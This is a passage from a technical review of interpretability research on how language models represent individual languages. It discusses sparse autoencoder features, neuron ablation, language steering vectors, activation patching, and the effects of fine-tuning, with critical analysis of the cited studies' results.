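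Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on English represent general concepts in a partly English form. Information about English would then be spread over many features that are also active on other languages. In support of this, the features they did not assign to any language were somewhat more active on English than on the other languages.

Feature splitting could have the same effect. Because English dominates the training text of most autoencoders, the dictionary may contain many narrow English features and no general one. The SAE-LAPE paper favours a similar explanation.

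LangFIR's random-token filter may also remove English features directly. Suppose a single token is enough to activate a feature, and a fraction $q$ of the vocabulary does so. The chance that the feature is active somewhere in a sequence of $n$ random tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 30 tokens and $q=0.3$, this probability is 0.99998, so the feature will almost certainly be active in all 100 random sequences and LangFIR will discard it. With $q=0.05$, the probability is only 0.79, and LangFIR will almost certainly keep the feature. LangFIR could easily discard a general feature for English words, because English words and word pieces make up so much of these vocabularies, but it would keep a Polish feature.

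The autoencoder's constant term, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, is another possibility. It is added to every reconstruction, and training on mostly English text should move it towards the average English activation. The autoencoder would then need features only for departures from English. This would fit the finding that most English-only neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are distinguished by their low values, because an SAE feature cannot be negative. Comparing the constant term with each language's mean activation would be a simple test of this conjecture.

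### Grammatical features shared between languages

All of these procedures exclude features that work the same way in every language. A feature for plural nouns with a mean activation of 4 in each language has a difference score of zero, however important it is to the model. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in Llama-3-8B, a base model trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, an instruction-tuned model built for 23 languages.

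They trained their own autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 16 of each model. They also trained a separate probe for every combination of language and grammatical concept, such as gender in French or tense in Turkish, using sentences with grammatical labels in 23 languages. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each probe's output. To a first approximation, changing a feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$ changes the output $m$ by

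$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a),$$

though they used a more accurate version of this estimate. For each probe they kept the 32 features with the largest effects and compared the lists across languages.

For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 32 with 50% overlap share about 21 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages have, such as grammatical number. Different concepts overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average, so most of the shared features do not just detect grammar in general.

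Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. This criterion is loose, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet it. But the most widely shared features accounted for most of the multilingual features' effect on the probes. In Llama-3-8B, removing all the multilingual features reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%.

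They also changed single features while the base Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting one feature to an unusually high or low value often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely affected the other two. This did not work for every concept, and some interventions produced broken text.

These results are compatible with language-specific features. A model could represent a French plural noun as the sum of a shared plural feature and a French feature, just as an SAE reconstructs any activation as a sum of features. The large majority of Tiny Aya's features are universal, which supports the same view, although "universal" here means only that a feature is active across many scripts, not that it has the same function in each.

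The extent of the sharing is less certain. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders mostly on English text, so the dictionaries may lack features for grammar that English does not have, such as the many cases of Finnish. The remaining features would be those that other languages share with English, which would make the overlap look larger than it is. The researchers checked that the autoencoders reconstruct text in other languages well, but reconstruction that is good on average can still miss a rare grammatical distinction.

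The overlap was about the same in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model does not need balanced training text to develop shared grammar. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models also differ in their pretraining. The overlap is also measured in the features that the probes use, and the model may use different features to generate text. Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the generated text.

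## Removing and adding language features

A feature that is active mainly on French text may still contribute nothing to the model's French. Researchers test this by removing the feature during a forward pass (ablation) or adding more of it (steering). They usually measure the effect by how well the model predicts existing text in each language, or by which language it writes in. Most of this work uses base models, and all the figures below come from them, so the figures don't show what these features do after instruction tuning.

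### Removing a feature's direction

Deng and colleagues remove features by directional ablation. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, they replace each residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

The number $\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the vector extends along the direction, and the subtraction sets it to zero. SAE directions are not all perpendicular, so other features also contribute a little along $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. Ablation removes those contributions too, even at tokens where the feature is inactive.

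For each language, Deng and colleagues ablated the two top-ranked features in a layer and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text. The increase varied greatly between layers.

Deng and colleagues also compared removing two French features at once with removing each one alone. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both raised the loss on French text by clearly more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum in every layer. They call the French result synergy and conclude that it holds among the features of any language. That conclusion is too broad, because the pattern appears only in some layers.

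Synergy may also be too strong a word. Suppose each feature adds one unit to a single French signal and the loss grows with the square of the missing amount. Removing one feature then raises the loss by 1 and removing both raises it by 4, twice the sum of the separate increases, even though the features' contributions simply add up. Redundancy would produce a similar pattern, because if later layers can use either feature, removing one does little harm and removing both does a lot. The Japanese result doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the French features barely affect Japanese.

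Wong and colleagues applied the same ablation to the features that LangFIR selects in Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 new sentences per language. Removing the top two Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese features substantially raised the loss in that language and hardly changed it in the others. English was the exception. The increases were generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese.

Wong and colleagues take the larger effects of ablation in late layers as further evidence that language information is concentrated near the output. These effects could also be larger because few layers remain to rebuild the missing signal. After an ablation in an early layer, the later layers can rebuild it from the rest of the vector, which still contains information about the language.

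### Suppressing and activating a language's features

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, the SAE-LAPE paper, describes a broader intervention on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers changed all of a language's features in all 16 layers at once. For each feature $j$, they added a fixed vector to the feed-forward output at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, z_j^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

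Here $z_j^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in their texts. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one activates it. Suppression differs from ablation because it subtracts the same amount at every token. If a feature's highest activation is 10 and $\alpha$ is −0.1, the method subtracts 1 whether the feature's activation at that token was 6 or 0. It therefore also shifts the model's activations along the feature's direction on text in other languages, where the feature was contributing nothing.

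The next table gives the results for seven of the 15 languages with $\alpha=-0.1$. The percentages are relative to each language's original perplexity, which ranges from about 10 for Hindi to 62 for Turkish.

| Suppressed features | Original perplexity | Rise in that language | Largest rise in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 24.0 | 9% | 4% (Turkish) |
| French | 18.4 | 14% | 7% (Portuguese) |
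| Hindi | 9.9 | 210% | 65% (Bulgarian) |
| Italian | 20.6 | 317% | 17% (Bulgarian) |
| Korean | 40.3 | 256% | 7% (Japanese) |
| Portuguese | 28.3 | 1,709% | 22% (Bulgarian) |
| Russian | 20.8 | 5% | 7% (Bulgarian) |

Suppressing a language's features usually harms that language most, though suppressing the Russian features harmed Bulgarian slightly more than Russian. The amount of harm varies greatly between languages, with a rise of only about 2% for English. The number of features doesn't explain this variation, since Russian has twice as many as German.

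Suppressing neurons was less selective than suppressing SAE features. When the researchers suppressed the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected, perplexity rose by 0.5 on Hindi and by 20.3 on Turkish. When they suppressed the Hindi SAE features, it rose by 20.8 on Hindi and 27.4 on Turkish, a much larger relative change for Hindi. As a control, they also suppressed or activated the features shared by all 15 languages, and both interventions raised perplexity modestly in every language.

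Activating a language's features has a different effect. With $\alpha=0.1$, activating the Italian features lowered perplexity on Italian by 0.5, but raised it by 202 on French, 114 on Spanish and 94 on Portuguese. The rise was only 4 on German and 1.5 on Japanese. One possible explanation is that the features made the model expect Italian words, and did so more easily in French or Spanish text, which is closer to Italian, than in German or Japanese text. Either way, the model could get much worse at predicting French text without losing any of its ability in French.

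### Steering the output language

To steer a model, researchers add a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to its activations while it generates text:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

The vector can be a difference between mean activations in two languages or a combination of SAE feature directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou and colleagues (2025) ranked the SAE features in each layer by the difference in mean activation between languages. They reported that they could often switch the output language by changing a small number of features in the middle to late layers.

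Deng and colleagues used SAE features only to decide when to steer. They gave a model text in one language and tried to make it continue in another. Their plain steering vector was the mean activation on text in the new language minus the mean on text in the original language, and they added it at every token. Adding it everywhere also disturbs text that was never in the original language, and steering several layers in a row made the results worse.

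Their remedy was a gate. The model receives the vector at a token only if the top two features for the original language are both active there:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + g(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad g(\mathbf{h}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_1(\mathbf{h})>0 \text{ and } f_2(\mathbf{h})>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If steering in one layer moves a token far enough from the original language, these features can become inactive, and the gated method then doesn't steer that token in the next layer. The researchers compared the gated method in three consecutive layers with the plain vector in one layer. The table shows their results, averaged over nine languages. Success is the share of continuations in the right language, and side-effect loss is the cross-entropy loss on text in other languages.

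| Model | Success: plain | Success: gated | Side-effect loss: plain | Side-effect loss: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 88.5% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 88.1% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 89.7% | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The gate's clearest benefit is less damage to other languages. With the gate, the side-effect loss was lower in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and language, and the success rate was higher in 21. The success rate for Spanish in Gemma 2 9B rose from 82.2% to 96.2%, but it fell from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B and from 88.4% to 78.0% for Thai in Llama-3.1-8B. Some reduction in damage is expected, because a text in a third language should rarely activate both features. The gate evidently still opens on some such texts, since the damage grew as the researchers steered more layers.

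### Sparse features against plain vectors

Wong and colleagues build the steering vector itself from SAE features. They multiply the direction of each selected feature by its mean activation on the target language and add the results:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j\in S}\bar f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

They scale this vector to length 1, multiply it by $\alpha$ and add it at the last token position each time the model generates a token. In the main test, they prompt the model to translate from English into "a target language" without naming one, so the steering has to determine the output language.

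The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs, which measures translation quality. BLEU alone can be misleading because it excludes outputs in the wrong language. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest methods had the highest BLEU score, 44.4, because it produced the right language for only a few unrepresentative sentences. The table gives averages over 12 target languages and three datasets.

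| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| LangFIR features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Plain difference in means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Difference in means of SAE activations | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Gated difference in means | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Language named in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR has the best average score of the steering methods, though its lead over the plain vector is only 0.2 points in the smallest model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single feature per language worked almost as well as the full set, and 10 sentences were enough to find it. Without filtering out the features that random tokens activate, the share of outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18.

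This comparison may understate how well the gated method works. Deng and colleagues designed it for three layers, but Wong and colleagues applied it to one so that all the methods were comparable.

LangFIR also had some complete failures that the averages don't show. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, compared with 23.7 and 19.7 for the plain vector. On Tatoeba, one of the three datasets, it produced no Czech, Turkish, Chinese or Dutch. Wong and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders varied in quality, and that settings tuned on only four languages didn't suit the other eight. Tuning on too few languages cannot explain the Chinese result, because Chinese was one of the four.

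Naming the language in the prompt beat every steering method on translation. It did worse on a second task, in which the model read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 19.4 for LangFIR, 18.9 for the plain vector and 10.8 for prompting. Even when the prompt told them to use the other language, the models almost always answered in English.

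This is weak evidence that steering is better than prompting. The models scored 13.2 with neither steering nor an instruction, so adding the instruction lowered the score, as did several steering methods. These are also base models, and a tuned model would probably follow the prompt much more often, so steering would help less.

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language steering, gives stronger support for simple methods. Wong and colleagues report that a plain difference in means on the residual stream consistently beat more complex approaches on this benchmark. Their own results mostly agree. Only LangFIR had a better average over the three models than the difference in means, and computing that difference from SAE activations instead lowered the average from 20.5 to 14.2. An SAE's reconstruction can discard part of a language difference, and a vector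 taken directly from the residual stream avoids that loss.

### Too much steering

Stronger steering makes the target language more likely, but it makes the output more useful only up to a point. When Wong and colleagues raised $\alpha$ too far in Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU dropped sharply while the share of outputs in the right language stayed fairly high. The model was producing words of the target language that no longer made sense together, which a language identifier would still count as a success.

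The SAE-LAPE experiments had the same problem. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B only the start-of-text marker and let it write freely, 100 times for each language and strength $\alpha$. GPT-4.1 judged whether the language had changed and whether the text was coherent. Higher values of $\alpha$ produced more text in the target language but also more incoherent or partly coherent text.

The threshold for a change was also low, since a single meaningful unit from another language was enough. An English sentence with one Spanish word would count. Some of the examples are still impressive. In one, the model wrote a request for Python code without steering. With the German features activated, it added code that kept Python's English keywords but printed a German sentence. That sentence began with a grammatical mistake, *In der Badezimmer* instead of *Im Badezimmer* ("in the bathroom").

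### The autoencoder's training text and the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* tests whether autoencoders trained on many languages produce better steering vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained one set of autoencoders on English Wikipedia and another on multilingual Wikipedia. Both sets used 2.1 billion tokens and the same architecture and settings, so the training text was the only intended difference.

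In the translation test, the researchers deliberately steered the model towards a different language from that of the instruction. The source sentence was always English, and the instruction was in one of 20 other languages, such as German. They steered the model towards each of the other 19. If steering overrides the language of the instruction, a German instruction with a vector for Turkish should produce a Turkish translation. They also tested summaries of 108 English articles in five languages.

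In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual autoencoders beat the English-only ones on every measure of output language and quality, for both tasks. The gains were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where translation quality and the semantic similarity of summaries improved, but the paper describes the accuracy of the output language only as competitive. The comparison used the best-performing steering layers, so it shows what each autoencoder can do once a good layer is known.

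To avoid that search, the paper proposes choosing the layer at which multilinguality equals separability, which is where both are 0.5 because the two scores add up to 1. Finding this layer doesn't require training an autoencoder or steering anything. But a score of 0.5 has no obvious special meaning, and a different choice of languages could change which layer reaches it.

The rule gives a sensible layer for Llama-3.1-8B, around 15 of 32. Wong and colleagues used a small validation set to find the best layer for each dataset, and chose layers 12 and 18 for LangFIR and layers 18 and 21 for the plain vector. They found that steering in earlier layers changed the language more often, while steering in later layers gave better translations, so the combined score was highest in the middle layers. Ablation had its largest effects in later layers of the same model, so the layer where a language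 feature matters most for prediction is evidently not the best place to change the language.

### Copying the language from another translation

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer use activation patching to examine how a model determines the language and content of its output. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the recipient run continue.

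Both runs contain the same content in different languages. The recipient run is a translation the model does badly, such as Kashmiri into Chinese, and the donor run is one it does well, such as Hindi into English. Each prompt has five worked examples and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers replace one vector, at that colon in one layer, and only before the model generates the first token.

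A successful patch could transfer the meaning of the sentence or only the intention to write English. Qian and Scherrer separate these with four kinds of donor:

- **Matched:** the state from the same sentence in the better translation direction.
- **Shuffled:** the state from a different sentence in that direction.
- **Mean:** the average state over all sentences in that direction, rescaled to a normal length.
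- **Mean difference:** the average donor state minus the average recipient state, which they add to the recipient's own state instead of replacing it.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence being translated.

They first used six pairs of directions in which the donor's target was English and the recipient's was not. In the base model Gemma 3 4B, patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors began to switch the output to English. The gain in chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with the English reference translation, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 for the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 for the shuffled one. The mean and mean-difference donors did at least as well. The state at layer 16 therefore supplied the same instruction to write English for every sentence.

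Content became available one layer later, at layer 17. When donor and recipient had the same target language, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79. The shuffled donor, which came from the wrong sentence, now lowered it by 2.35, as one would expect if the vector carried content. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

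Transfer to most languages other than English and the other well-resourced Latin-script languages worked only from about layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two other base models. The next table also gives their measure of how well each autoencoder reconstructs the state at the patched position, $1-\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\|/\|\mathbf{h}\|$, where 1 is perfect.

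| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English appears | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content appears | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Related target languages separate | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| SAE reconstruction fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

The order was the same in all three models but least clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13.

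The paper calls the first stage an English default. The evidence for this comes mainly from the logit lens, and so has that method's usual weaknesses. In the logit lens results, English function words became more likely in the middle layers even when the target was Nynorsk. Patching alone shows only that the model commits to an English target earlier than to most others, because the donor prompts in those tests included an explicit request for English.

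### Why sparse features failed to produce English

If a few SAE features carry the English signal, changing them should have the same effect as the patch. Qian and Scherrer tested this in Gemma 3 4B with features from Gemma Scope 2. They checked by hand which features matched the two languages and kept three to seven per layer. Then they removed the features of the recipient's language, added those of the donor's language, or did both.

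At the layer where English appears, the matched, mean and mean-difference donors made 76–97% of outputs English. With the sparse features, 0–5% of outputs were English, the same as with no intervention. Larger dictionaries, more features and four times the strength made no difference.

The researchers also measured how much of the direction from the average recipient state to the average donor state the SAE features could express. If $\mathbf{r}$ is that direction and the columns of $X_k$ are the top $k$ feature directions, the explained share is

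$$R_k^2 = 1-\frac{\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\|\mathbf{r}-X_k\boldsymbol\beta\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}.$$

Fifty features captured a 0.80 share of the direction at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The share was lowest at layers 15 and 16, where the direction had begun to control the language. Using 100 features instead raised the share at layer 15 only to 0.54.

Poor reconstruction is not an obvious explanation in this model, since fidelity was at least 0.90. In another test, the researchers subtracted from each matched donor the features particular to its sentence. This improved the switch to English by 4.6 chrF++ points at layer 16 but harmed it from layer 17 onward, with a loss of 18.5 points by layer 28. The test showed that the same autoencoders capture real information, because their features tracked the arrival of content at the layer that patching had identified.

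But the small missing part may still matter even when average fidelity is high. With a fidelity of 0.90, the error is still a tenth as long as the state, and part of the English signal could be in that error. English is also the language for which researchers have had the most trouble finding specific features, so a feature-based intervention that fails to produce English might work for Polish.

Wong and colleagues provide some evidence that sparse features can change the output language. They used the same base model as Qian and Scherrer, also with Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, and on Tatoeba their features put 72% of outputs into the intended language on average. However, they were steering away from English with a prompt that left the target language open, and they added the vector at every generation step. Qian and Scherrer intervened only once, and their prompt named another language and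 gave five examples of it. Sparse features may be enough to determine the language when the prompt leaves it open, but not when the prompt clearly specifies another one. Kojima and colleagues similarly found that intervening on neurons usually failed to change the language once the prompt had specified it.

In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the sparse features again produced almost no English, compared with 50–79% for the dense donors. The low reconstruction fidelity makes this failure harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and Scherrer found no feature exclusive to one language and didn't run the test. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues found useful language features in that model with a smaller Llama Scope dictionary. Imperfect reconstruction didn't prevent this because they added or removed directions in the original state instead of replacing it with the autoencoder's version.

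Related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma 3 4B, 50 features explained 91–95% of the direction separating Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing those features did not switch the language. The autoencoder did not cause this failure, because even patching in the complete matched state switched only 6–7% of outputs at those layers, against 0–3% without patching. In a similar pair with English as the donor's target, 76% switched at the same layer.

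The signal for Nynorsk or Swedish was therefore easy to describe with a few features, but the state before the first word didn't determine which language the model wrote. One possible reason is that the two languages share many words. A Nynorsk sentence and a Swedish one can both begin with *Det* ("it"), so the language may not be settled until a later word, when the patch is no longer applied but the prompt still specifies Nynorsk.

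Qian and Scherrer changed one vector in one layer at a time. They caution that a signal that failed there could still act through other tokens or through several layers together, and that a different autoencoder or selection rule might find features that work. They also selected their examples with an automatic translation metric that can be less reliable for languages with little data. They propose testing larger and instruction-tuned models next.

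### Predicting a language and choosing one

The ablation and patching results are easier to reconcile if prediction has two parts. Suppose the next word $w$ exists only in language $\ell$. The model's probability for it is the probability of continuing in that language multiplied by the probability of the word within the language. The loss is then

$$-\log P(w) = -\log P(\ell) - \log P(w\mid \ell).$$

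In the middle of a French text, the model is almost certain that French will continue. Suppose $P(\text{French})$ is 0.98 and the right word has a probability of 0.2 within French. If removing a feature halves the word's probability within French to 0.1, the loss rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model is worse at French but still 98% likely to write it. If removing a different feature halves $P(\text{French})$ to 0.49, the loss rises by the same amount, but the model will switch to another language about half the time.

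A rise in loss on French text cannot distinguish these cases. The features that Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues removed help to predict particular languages, but this doesn't show that they determine the language of an answer. That language often depends on the prompt, when the answer doesn't yet contain any text to continue. Conversely, the vector that switches Gemma 3 4B to English could affect which language the model answers in without making it any better or worse at English.

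Steering tests the choice of language more directly, but it shows only that a large enough push can change the language, not that the model normally uses the same direction to choose it. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could ablate a feature just before an answer begins and add up the probabilities of the first tokens by language. Ablating a feature that controls the choice should move probability from one language to another, while ablating one that only helps with vocabulary or grammar should mostly change which words are likely within the same language.

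## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could create a language feature the base model lacked, move an existing one to another layer or direction, or leave it where it was and change how strongly it is active. To tell these apart, researchers need checkpoints of the same model from before and after fine-tuning, the same text for both, and a measure that is comparable between them. Few studies have all of this, and several start from a model that had already been fine-tuned to some extent.

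Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so neuron 500 in layer 20 is the same coordinate before and after. This makes neurons easier to match across the two models than SAE features, whose identity depends on the dictionary.

### Whether the same neurons stay language-specific

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, counted neurons before and after multilingual alignment, which trains a model to reason in other languages as it does in English. They call their main model, MistralMathOctopus-7B, the base model, but it had already been fine-tuned on mathematics problems in several languages.

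In the researchers' alignment method, the language model writes several solutions to a problem in a language such as Thai. A separate translation model scores each solution by how probable it is as a translation of the English solution, and further training teaches the language model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They used 10,000 preference pairs for each language.

They then computed activation probabilities on solutions to MGSM problems in ten languages and gave each neuron a modified LAPE score:

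$$\mathrm{score}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \ln \tilde p_j^k - \lambda \max_k p_j^k.$$

The second term favours neurons that are often active in at least one language. The researchers kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, then counted the languages in which each neuron's activation probability was above the 95th percentile of all the probabilities. They call a neuron language-specific if that count is one, language-related if it is two to nine, and general if it is all ten.

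After alignment, the model had fewer language-specific neurons and more of the other two kinds. When the researchers aligned only Chinese and German with English, those two languages lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons each and gained 232 shared ones. The other languages lost an average of 36 and gained 205. Accuracy rose in most of these other languages, including French, which went from 56.8% to 69.2% without French alignment data.

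These changes are small. Before alignment, the average non-English language had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 shared ones. The increase in shared neurons counts each neuron once for every language that shares it, so the whole increase could come from a few hundred of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons.

Changing the test problems altered the set of language-specific neurons more than alignment did. About 96% of these neurons were the same before and after alignment, but only 81% were the same when Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and switched from MGSM to another set of mathematics problems. For language-related neurons, the overlap was about 92% in both comparisons.

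A small change in activation probability can also move a neuron into a different category. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a neuron has an activation probability of 0.55 in German and 0.49 in Chinese. If alignment raises the Chinese figure to 0.51, the neuron changes from German-specific to shared. The results therefore fit a slight change in how often existing neurons are active, with little sign of new language neurons. Zhang and colleagues ran their deactivation tests on the models before alignment, so it is unknown whether the newly shared neurons caused the gains in accuracy.

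Heavier training appears at first to give similar results. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct separately for eight translation directions, to and from English for each of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each direction had between 5 and 10 million sentence pairs. They selected language-specific neurons with a method like LAPE, applied separately to the source text and the translation. The table shows the number of neurons for each Indian language as source and as target.

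| Language | As source: before | As source: after | As target: before | As target: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 542 | 1,004 | 697 | 743 |
| Bengali | 701 | 827 | 665 | 780 |
| Tamil | 950 | 2,562 | 557 | 1,370 |
| Telugu | 546 | 1,094 | 574 | 706 |

The source-side increases were mostly at the first layer, which suggests better recognition of the language's tokens. On the target side, only Tamil rose by more than a quarter.

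Gain and colleagues put more weight on the rise from 1,680 to 3,472 "Hindi" neurons on the target side of Hindi-to-English translation. But the target text is English, as it is for the other three languages, so these neurons cannot be specific to writing Hindi. They may respond to traces of Hindi in the translation or to the subjects of the Hindi test set.

Gain and colleagues compare two models by measuring how often each neuron in a layer is active on the same kind of text, then taking the cosine similarity of the two models' activation frequencies. Separately tuned models typically had a similarity above 0.98 to each other in the middle and upper layers. They were less similar to the original instruction-tuned model. The researchers conclude that tuning for different languages modifies a shared set of neurons rather than a separate set for each language.

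The conclusion is plausible for the bulk of the neurons, but this measure could easily miss the language-specific ones. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 9,900 are active 40% of the time in both models. The other 100 are never active in one model and active half the time in the other. The cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9{,}900\times 0.4^2}{9{,}900\times 0.4^2 + 100\times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

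One neuron in a hundred, about the share that LAPE selects, could thus go from silent to very active without bringing the score below 0.98.

The models' behaviour changed far more than this score suggests. On English-to-Bengali translation, the original model had a chrF score of 23.5, while the model tuned for English to Hindi scored 0.6. A score that low means the output shared almost no characters with the reference translations, as would happen if the model wrote Hindi whatever language the prompt requested.

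Le and Li tested whether neurons found in a base model still matter after fine-tuning. They used CRANE, their relevance-based method, to find neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Base, then masked the same neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Masked neurons | English: base | English: chat | Chinese: base | Chinese: chat | Vietnamese: base | Vietnamese: chat |
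|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 12.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons look more selective in the chat model than in the base model. Masking them removed most of the Vietnamese accuracy above chance in both models, but did much less harm to English in the chat model.

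However, all three masks, including those for English and Chinese, hurt Vietnamese most in the chat model. Vietnamese may be the easiest of the three languages to disrupt. Le and Li didn't mask random neurons in the chat model, so they cannot rule this out. On open-ended questions graded from 1 to 10, masking the English neurons lowered the chat model's Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 3.2, while masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered it only to 4.9.

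The test shows that some neurons important in the base model remain important after tuning. It cannot identify neurons that became important only after tuning, because Le and Li didn't repeat the selection on the chat model.

### Changes in the last layers

If most neurons keep their roles, fine-tuning may still change what the layers jointly represent. Gain and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They ran the same inputs through two models and collected the hidden states at one layer in matrices $H_a$ and $H_b$, with one row per input and the mean subtracted. The table $K_a=H_aH_a^{\top}$ then gives the similarity of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $K_b$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

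$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_a(i,j)\,K_b(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_a(i,j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_b(i,j)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the similarities between inputs are the same in both models, up to an overall scale, and near 0 if the two sets of similarities have little in common.

For translation out of English, CKA between the original and tuned models on the target text was about 0.9 two layers before the end and only 0.15 to 0.29 at the last layer. For translation into English, it was still 0.69 to 0.82 at the last layer. The original model could barely write the four Indian languages, with an average BLEU score of 2.3, so tuning had to change the model much more for translation out of English.

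A test with merged models gives some causal evidence that the last layers matter for translating into a particular language. Gain and colleagues merged the weights of the four models that translate out of English, which destroyed most of their translation ability. They then replaced the merged model's last five layers with those of the model tuned for the target language. Average BLEU rose from 3.6 to 7.2, compared with 4.2 when they replaced five random earlier layers. The separately tuned models averaged 18.2, so restoring the last layers recovered only about a quarter of the lost BLEU.

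Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) suggest in *Decodable but Not Detachable* that instruction tuning moves language-specific processing towards the output. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. A neuron's share for one of these four categories is its mean absolute activation on that category divided by the sum of its mean absolute activations on all four. A neuron that responds equally to all four has a share of 0.25 for each.

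Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60. Masking the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a language or for code raised the loss on that kind of text by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 more than random masking did, depending on the model. A rise of 1.8 multiplies perplexity by about six. Loss on the other kinds of text hardly changed.

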